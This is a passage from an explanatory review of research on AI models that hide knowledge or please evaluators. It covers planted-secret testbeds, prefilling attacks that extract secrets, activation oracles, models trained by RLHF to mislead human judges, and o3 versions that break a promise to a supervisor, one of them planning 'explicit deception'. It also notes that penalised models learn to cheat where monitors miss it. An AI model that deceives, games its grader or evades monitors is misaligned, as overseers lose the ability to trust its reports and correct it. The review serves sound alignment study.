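In three other test cases, telling the algorithm about the user's beliefs produced the best policy, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these results to luck. The method also requires developers to know what a person believes about every possible sequence of events, which nobody does in a complicated environment. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), instead represents a belief by how strongly certain features seem present in the AI's behavior.

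Another approach is to give the full record to a second AI. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can remove the incentive to deceive if a perfect verifier checks the second AI's accusations and the penalty exceeds the gain from deception.

### How the assumptions differ

Lang and colleagues describe an evaluator who is competent but can't see everything. In a post about the work, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, one author notes that evaluators can also go wrong because they lack expertise or time, and leaves those causes to future research. Friedl and colleagues also study an evaluator with limited information, but they assume the evaluator has a correct model of the world, while Lang and colleagues allow the evaluator's beliefs to be badly wrong.

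The two papers also define deception differently. For Friedl and colleagues, an answer is dishonest only if it differs from what the AI believes. The other paper's concept, deceptive inflation, depends on the user's errors and the AI's apparent value, and does not require the AI to have beliefs or intentions. An AI that learned by trial and error to discard error messages would count as deceptive, even if it had no representation of what the user would conclude. So a policy can show deceptive inflation without containing any unreported knowledge.

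Lang and colleagues also assume that what the user sees depends only on the state of the environment, which leaves out anything the AI tells people about its actions. Their definitions still apply to questions and answers if a correct answer is worth 1 and the evaluator is always certain. Suppose the code-checking AI switches from the true answer "incorrect", which the engineer rejects, to the false answer "correct", which the engineer accepts. Overestimation and the answer's apparent value rise, while underestimation and the answer's true value fall, so the instrumental policy shows both failures at once.

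That comparison works for errors the evaluator makes during training, as in Theorem 5.1. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and an AI that perfectly maximizes the reward it was trained on, so their theorem doesn't cover cases where training feedback is perfect and the evaluator makes errors later. Theorem 5.2 covers those cases, but it can't be used to predict which policy training will produce, because that depends on how real networks generalize.

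## Experiments on models given something to hide

If an experimenter fails to get a model to reveal that a bearing is cracked, they can't tell whether the method is bad or the model missed the crack.

Researchers avoid this difficulty by planting the knowledge. They train a model to have a secret, a habit or a false answer, usually train it to deny having it, and then test whether someone else can find it. Because they know what they planted, they can mark every attempt right or wrong. A success shows that a method can recover planted knowledge that the model doesn't report. It doesn't show that ordinary training would lead a model to conceal anything, because the researchers caused the concealment.

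### Early testbeds

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the diamond-in-the-vault example from the 2021 ELK report into thousands of short computer programs. Each program puts a "Diamond" object in a vault, lets a robber and a protector act on it, and then takes three measurements: the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In some programs, the robber takes the diamond, but other code has altered the vault so that all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

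The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector of the diamond itself. They had 5,000 simple programs in which nothing could fake the measurements and 20,000 harder ones, a tenth of which faked all three measurements. They couldn't use the true answers for the harder programs to train the detector. They scored each method by how often it ranked a real diamond above a faked one, a measure called AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

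Four methods beat simple baselines such as training only on the trusted programs, but they did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. One of the four trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a fact from a model's internal activity, to recognize signs that something had interfered with the measurements. It used programs in which the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests interference. This probe also did best on a set of stories about an AI with a profit target. But on a fourth dataset, about whether computer code is correct or merely passes its tests, the simple baselines beat the new methods. Roger and colleagues considered that dataset the closest to a problem developers would soon face, and the diamond programs the least realistic.

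They planted the tampering in the data but didn't train the model to locate the diamond, so a failure could mean that the model never located it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by training 96 models, made from eight existing ones and twelve sets of questions, to answer correctly in some contexts and incorrectly in others. The models answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and make a systematic error if "Bob" does. In the addition task, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

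The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. For Alice, the true answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. These two possibilities correspond to the intended and instrumental policies. Testing on Bob's questions, where the two answers can differ, shows which one the probe learned to track.

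Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers. The floor is the score of a probe that has learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. With $A$ for AUROC, the best method's average scores give

$$\frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}} = \frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

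which they report, from unrounded scores, as 75%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%. A separate detector, which had seen only Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

A network computes in successive layers. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's wrong answers.

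The study also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It looks for a pattern in the activity that gives opposite answers for a statement and its negation, so in principle people could train it on questions they can't answer. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions, so it lost the advantage of needing no labels.

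Training rewarded these models for correct answers whenever Alice appeared, which strongly encouraged them to keep computing the truth. A model trained only on the verdicts of mistaken inspectors would not be rewarded this way, and its representation of the truth might be harder to find.

### Secrets that models deny

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret and deny having it. They made three kinds:

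- A word-game model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another model gives advice suited to a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying that it knows the user's gender.
- The third obeys an instruction written in Base64, a code that looks like random characters, and won't reveal what the instruction says.

The first two use Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the third uses Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The researchers checked that each model had its secret. For example, when they asked the word-game model for hints about any word, it consistently gave hints about the planted one.

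A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. In the baseline, it saw only a question and the tested model's reply. The most effective technique was *prefilling*, in which the researchers write the beginning of the tested model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. A variant has the model write the user's next message instead. With these techniques, the auditor guessed correctly over 90% of the time on the gender and hidden-instruction models.

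Almost no method revealed the secret word when the researchers asked for it directly. They found that training had suppressed the English word itself, and prefilling worked noticeably better when they asked for the word in another language.

The researchers also gave the auditor information from inside the models, such as the words that a middle layer's activity most resembles. This usually helped, but less than prefilling. A model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret often doesn't show up in the model's activity during a refusal. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original models, before planting any secrets. Those readings helped the auditor only with the hidden instruction, because the original Llama could already decode some Base64.

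The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, had a 50% chance of guessing the gender, and had five guesses at the instruction. Planting a secret in a model can also leave unnatural traces. For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the word-game and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. That biased the models' activity toward their secrets and made the internal methods "unrealistically effective" on the word game. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much ordinary chat.

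### Training a second model to describe the first

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's internal activity. To use such an *activation oracle*, researchers record the target model's activity at some point in a text, as a list of numbers $v$. They put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt and add $v$ to the oracle's own activity $h$ at that position:

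$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length, so the added part is always as large as the oracle's own activity. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as what the secret word is.

The oracles learned from about a million questions with known answers. The questions covered what instructions the target model had received, whether a statement was true, and which words came just before or after the recorded activity. None came from a model with a planted secret, so the method depends on the oracles generalizing from questions people can check to new ones.

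There was some transfer. On the secret-word models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity, and on the hidden instructions it scored 59% against 52%. In another test, the researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle only the activity produced by a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for details such as the person's favorite food, the oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model with no oracle training. The models that had learned the facts could state over 80% of them when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of what those models could state.

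Later tests found more problems. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for details. Many apparent successes also had a simpler explanation, which is that an oracle can reconstruct the text near the recorded activity and answer from that, as anyone who read the text could.

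*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that some poor results came from how answers were scored. On one yes-or-no task, an oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No", yet the probability it gave to "Yes" distinguished the cases fairly well (AUROC 0.83). The paper's improved training made the answers more specific, but the oracles still hallucinated frequently.

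Asking repeatedly helps identify the reliable answers. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were correct. Among the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes another improvement, which is to make the oracle choose from a list of possible answers. This raised the accuracy of all four oracles tested and more than doubled it for one. But someone has to put the right answer on the list, which isn't possible if nobody has thought of it.

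### Training a model to review itself

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) tried to get the report from the model itself. They trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that stayed off while the model did its normal work. After the model answered, they switched the adapter on and inserted a sentence telling the model to review honestly what it had done. The model then wrote a review that ended in "pass" or "fail". Training the adapter can't change the model's ordinary answers, because the adapter is off when the model writes them.

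The test used a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had built as an auditing exercise. They had trained it to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as one toward answers that give countries' populations in parentheses, and to deny doing so. Half the responses under review exploited one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
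| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the responses | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract contrasts 96% accuracy with "near 0%", but those numbers measure different things. A model that denies everything catches no exploiting responses and still averages 50% accuracy. Ordinary Llama is a more informative baseline, because it had never learned the invented biases and still caught almost half the exploiting responses from the text alone. The improvement to explain is therefore from ordinary Llama's 72.2% to 96.0%. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the inserted sentence, so the exact figure may be slightly too high.

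The written reviews are better evidence that the model was reporting something it had learned. Many described the invented biases, and some named a fictional Oxford study connected with them, which a reader could hardly have guessed from one response. When the researchers turned on the adapter in an empty conversation and asked the model about its habits, it listed several, including asking for tips when it answers in German.

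Dietz and colleagues warn that the adapter may also have learned shortcuts. Another AI wrote the reviews it trained on, so it could learn to predict what that reviewer would write, which is the instrumental policy. To estimate how much this mattered, they used a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and swapped the instructions in the test data so that they no longer matched the responses. An adapter trained on Gemma's own responses lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. They then repeated the test with responses written by a different model, Qwen. Gemma could have no inside knowledge of how Qwen produced those, so any loss had to come from shortcuts. This time it was 4.5 points. The remaining

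$$9.2 - 4.5 = 4.7$$

points are their estimate of the effect of Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. By this estimate, shortcuts mattered about as much as self-knowledge. The subtraction assumes that shortcuts work equally well on both models' responses, and it doesn't tell us how much of the 96% on the larger model came from either source.

The adapters also did badly at detecting made-up statistics unless they had trained on examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, in which case the adapter had no hidden knowledge to report.

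### How much the planting matters

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) showed in *AuditBench* that the results depend strongly on how researchers plant a behavior. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the habit from documents describing it and others from sample conversations showing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger form of that training.

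An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second AI write many text openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Activation oracles helped on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on those models, but only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

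A model trained on documents about its habit already has a description of the habit in words, which may be why it is easier to audit. The factory's model was never trained on text describing a particular bearing as cracked, so in this respect it is more like the models that are harder to audit.

Researchers who plant a secret in a model also have a clean copy from before they planted it. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on such copies. In 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested what happens without a clean copy by training an oracle on a model that already had a fixation on Italian food, then using it to examine other models. The oracle rarely detected the same fixation in them, but it detected a fixation on submarines about as well as an oracle trained on a clean model did. The researchers suggest that an oracle learns to ignore anything present throughout its training,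 because no correct answer in that training mentions it.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the same failure with five secret words. An oracle trained on a model that hid the word "moon" became bad at reporting "moon" but could still report other words. A probe could find the missing word in the oracle's activity, so the oracle had picked it up without reporting it. The oracle was usually confident in its wrong answer, so its confidence did not help identify errors. If a bad habit develops gradually during a model's training, developers may have no copy without it to train an oracle on.

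*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tests similar methods on models that Chinese developers trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often make false statements about these topics but sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. On a set of 90 questions, the researchers got more true answers by having the model continue plain text outside the chat format, by showing it examples of truthful answers, and by training it further on honesty about unrelated subjects. None of the methods eliminated the false answers. This test is more realistic than planting a secret in a model because the concealment comes from the training of widely used models, although that training was still meant to suppress the facts.

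Casademunt and colleagues scored the answers against a list of over 1,500 facts, which they got from an uncensored model. Every experiment of this kind needs an answer key, and Mallen and colleagues say that this is why they didn't use questions that human experts struggle with. Researchers often also use known answers to tune their methods before the final test. Cywiński and colleagues tuned their prefilled openings on a separate set of prompts, and Karvonen and colleagues tried two wordings of each question and kept the one that worked better on a separate set. An engineer looking for cracks that no inspector can find has no solved cases to tune a method on. People also already have words for the planted secrets, so these experiments don't test whether a method could translate a concept that only the model has.

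## Experiments on whether training teaches models to please the evaluator

To find out whether ordinary training leads models to conceal things, researchers have to train a model under an evaluator with realistic limits, or compare versions of a model from different stages of such training.

If training produces more false answers that please the evaluator, there could be three explanations. The model may have the correct answer and withhold it, as BAD does. It may have learned persuasive habits, such as a confident tone, that raise its score whether or not the answer is right. Or it may not have the answer, and training only changes how its guesses read. Only withholding involves information that the model has and people lack. An experimenter can test for withholding by keeping the question the same, changing what the model expects the evaluator to reward, and checking whether its answer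 changes.

### Human judges with a few minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's work. The study used models with 7 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test, an average of 34 per problem.

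For the passages, the researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts about answers and arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This reward stood in for human judgment, since people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. It correlated with the judges' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

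The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They evaluated answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Passages (reward from verdicts on arguments) | Passages (reward from Chatbot Arena) | Programs |
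| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in how often judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the worst case, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random.

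After training, the models were better at making up evidence that sounded relevant, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before training, a model might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B, which was easy to catch. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of those tests. One program that did so passed only 26.8% of the official tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its judge wrote, so the judge could tell it was wrong. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

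When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the evaluator's limits caused the problem, because reinforcement learning made the models misleading only when the reward shared people's weaknesses.

Persuasive habits and ignorance can explain these results even if the model has no hidden knowledge. A model rewarded for passing two easy tests can learn to write code that handles simple inputs without representing where the code fails. The figures for wrong answers that judges accepted cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it may never have known many of the right answers.

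Wen and colleagues probed the models' internals with a method adapted from one that had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own models, it did little better than chance. They conclude that methods for detecting deception that was trained in deliberately may fail on deception that arises unintentionally. The warning is fair, but the probe would also have failed if the models had no internal sign that their answers were wrong.

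Later work found similar effects with automated scoring. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) put models in four kinds of game with loopholes in the rules or the scoring, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Adding a monitor to catch cheating doesn't necessarily help. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

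### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of those results required the models to represent their evaluators. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research set out to measure to what extent models do. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. Reward-seeking extends the instrumental policy from answers to actions.

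A model's written reasoning is an incomplete measure of how often it tries to please the evaluator. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with users *because* graders would reward that.

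Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them on fictional documents. One example concerns two equivalent ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a compact "comprehension" or a longer loop:

1. They describe a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. A language model turns each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might simply imitate that.
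3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for how often a copy uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and another party $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure is

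$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents need to describe two parties' preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, and then follow it to satisfy users. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership supported the law, and started using comprehensions.

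To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap always favored the party the version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing preference for the grader. Their explanation is plausible. That version still moved toward users compared with the original, so changes in the gap are more informative than its exact size.

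The measure was also higher for models that cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained versions of two models to exploit flaws in their scoring. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

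### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four saved versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three choices of programming style, six pairs of parties, and both directions of preference. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation.

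On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. The models changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets that the researchers analyzed separately, and they don't know why.

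Programming style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

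| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In terms of odds, the change of belief made a broken promise about twice as likely in the early version:

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.24/0.76} \approx 2.1$$

The same calculation gives a factor of about 68 for the late version. In a second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was also small early in the run and large later.

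The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before training on any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. Its honesty depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward, so the same model could look trustworthy under one grader and not under another.

Ignorance doesn't explain this result, because the model had just made the promise, and it kept the promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader cared about honesty. Fixed persuasive habits don't explain it either, because the two copies began with the same habits and differed only in what their documents said about the grader and the leadership. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as a striking example, the late version plans to make the promise and then use the tool anyway, and calls this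 "explicit deception". This is much closer to withholding the truth than anything in the 2024 experiments.

The experiment shows a model giving up honesty when it predicts a reward for doing so. It doesn't test whether the model reports facts that nobody can check, so it still isn't quite an example of the inaccessible information problem. The supervisor could discover the broken promise from a record of the tools the model used.

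The run also lacked a second o3 trained for the same length of time with a more accurate grader, so the results can't separate the effect of grading mistakes from that of more reinforcement learning. Even a perfect grader rewards a model that correctly predicts it. The gap might also have grown because later versions absorb documents better or reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues found that none of these explanations adequately accounted for the change.

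In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect during a training course and did not find it. The experiment used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so the negative result doesn't refute the one on o3, but it counts against assuming that every reinforcement learning run makes a model more reward-seeking.

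### What makes a trait spread

Reinforcement learning has a model make several attempts at a task, scores them, and makes the better attempts more likely in future. If the better attempts happen to share some trait, that trait spreads too, even if it did nothing to earn the score. Evolutionary biologists describe the same effect in populations with the Price equation. In a simple form, it is

$$\Delta \bar{T} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, T)$$

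where $T$ is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, $\Delta \bar{T}$ is the change in the share of attempts that have it, and $w$ is the factor by which training multiplies an attempt's probability. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have a very confident tone, and one round of training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.5 on average. The share rises to 15%, and the covariance is $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$, which is exactly the increase.

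*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on a small simulated policy in which reward depends on the quality of an action and the trait is only correlated with quality. The equation tracked the trait's rise and fall very well. A trait that no action displayed couldn't spread, however useful it might have been. This could explain how persuasive habits arise. If confident answers score better, confidence spreads, even if the model has no representation of the people who find it convincing.

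Reward-seeking needs such a representation, so it is less obvious why training would lead to reward-seeking when simpler habits also score well. *Physics of RL*, a post that studies the question with a toy model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the whole training budget can double the weight of a successful strategy 20 times. A narrow trick that works in only one environment starts with a weight of 1, while reward-seeking starts at $2^{-10}$, about a thousandth, because it is less natural for the model.

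| Environments | Weight of each narrow trick where it works | Weight of reward-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $2^{20}$ | $2^{10}$ |
| 2 | $2^{10}$ | $2^{10}$ |
| 4 | $2^{5}$ | $2^{10}$ |

With one environment, the trick gets all 20 doublings and keeps its lead. With four environments, each trick gets five doublings, while reward-seeking still gets all 20 because training strengthens it in every environment, and it ends up with 32 times the weight of any single trick. This generously assumes that what a model learns about pleasing one grader carries over completely to the others.

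In the more careful toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough. The variety needed forms a roughly straight line when plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. The toy model can't show how likely reward-seeking is at the start of training in a real network.

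Testing arguments like this one requires measurements from real training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and coauthors introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, wants to give the field a shared basis for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

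Højmark and colleagues expect that varied training, the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, will fail against reward-seeking. They reason that a model that correctly predicts its grader will do well however the training varies. In a well-known example of a simpler mistake, a game-playing AI was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin during training would expose that mistake.

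Like reward-seeking, answering truthfully earns full marks in every environment where the evaluator is right. Varied environments should therefore help both policies against narrow tricks, without by themselves favoring either. Which policy training favors depends on the head start each has in the network and, as in the bearing example, on how many predictable mistakes evaluators make.

### Whether honest behavior carries over

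There is also evidence that training can make models more honest in situations it didn't cover. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, for 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. The model improved on the same traits in subject areas left out of training, did better on separate alignment tests, and became more resistant to prompts that asked it to adopt a harmful persona.

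The effects were much weaker on the other models Samyani and Jozdien tried. They suspect that their artificial training data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Neither explanation would undermine the main result, but they haven't yet shown that the method works on stronger models.

Improvement on new subjects supports the view that honesty generalizes, but a reward-seeking model might improve in the same way. If it learns that graders like truthfulness, it will be truthful wherever it expects a grader to check, including in most alignment tests. The late version of o3 did almost exactly this when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the o3 work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn that training against bad behavior may change only what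 a model believes about its rewards. They also cite an earlier study in which alignment training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

Applying their method to a model after honesty training could distinguish the two possibilities. If the model stayed truthful even when it believed its grader rewarded something else, that would be much stronger evidence than a high score on another test.

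New subjects are also different from questions that are too hard for the evaluator to judge, because an evaluator may be able to check answers in medicine or education just as well as in the original subject. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions and got them to work on hard ones, but the probes extracted the truth from a model's internal activity while the model kept giving Bob's wrong answers.

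To test a model's own answers, researchers could reward correct answers to easy questions and then ask hard questions for which they have an answer key but the evaluator doesn't. They would also need separate evidence that the model knows the hard answers. They could then add a few predictable mistakes to the training labels, gradually add more, and measure how many it takes before the model starts giving the evaluator's answer to questions it could have answered correctly.

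## Signs of unreported knowledge in ordinary language models

Other studies look for unreported knowledge in models where researchers haven't planted any. The most careful measurements concern ordinary facts, such as who wrote a book.

### Facts that models recognize but don't produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer.

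A single reply is a poor measure of knowledge, because a model's replies vary with the wording of the question and with chance. Gekhman and colleagues therefore define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers, $B$ the set of plausible wrong answers, and $S$ any score computed from the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order:

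$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, b) \text{ with } S(a) > S(b)}{|A| \times |B|}$$

A model knows the answer perfectly according to a given score if $K = 1$ for that score. An *external* score uses only the probabilities a model gives to words, such as its probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The *internal* score comes from a probe trained on other questions. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks answers better than every external score.

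The researchers sampled 1,000 candidate answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had never produced it. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 scored six candidates.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
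| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma usually answered "BMW" and never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe put both correct answers on top.

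The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. This share fell to 7.2% when the test also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%.

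"Perfect" knowledge in this sense is weaker than the word suggests, because the probe gave even its top choice, "Volvo Buses", a score of 0.465, rating it slightly more likely wrong than right. The practical gain was also small. Using the probe to choose among a model's own 1,000 replies raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if someone who knew the correct answer had always added it to the list.

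### Poor recall as an explanation

Training seems unlikely to reward a model for naming the wrong bus manufacturer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) proposes the simpler explanation that models store many facts they can't retrieve on demand.

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the passage that precedes it in the original article. It *knows* the fact if it can also answer ordinary questions about it in both directions. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail to say which band played its first concert there. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning. Across the models, reasoning let them recall 40–65% of the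 facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly.

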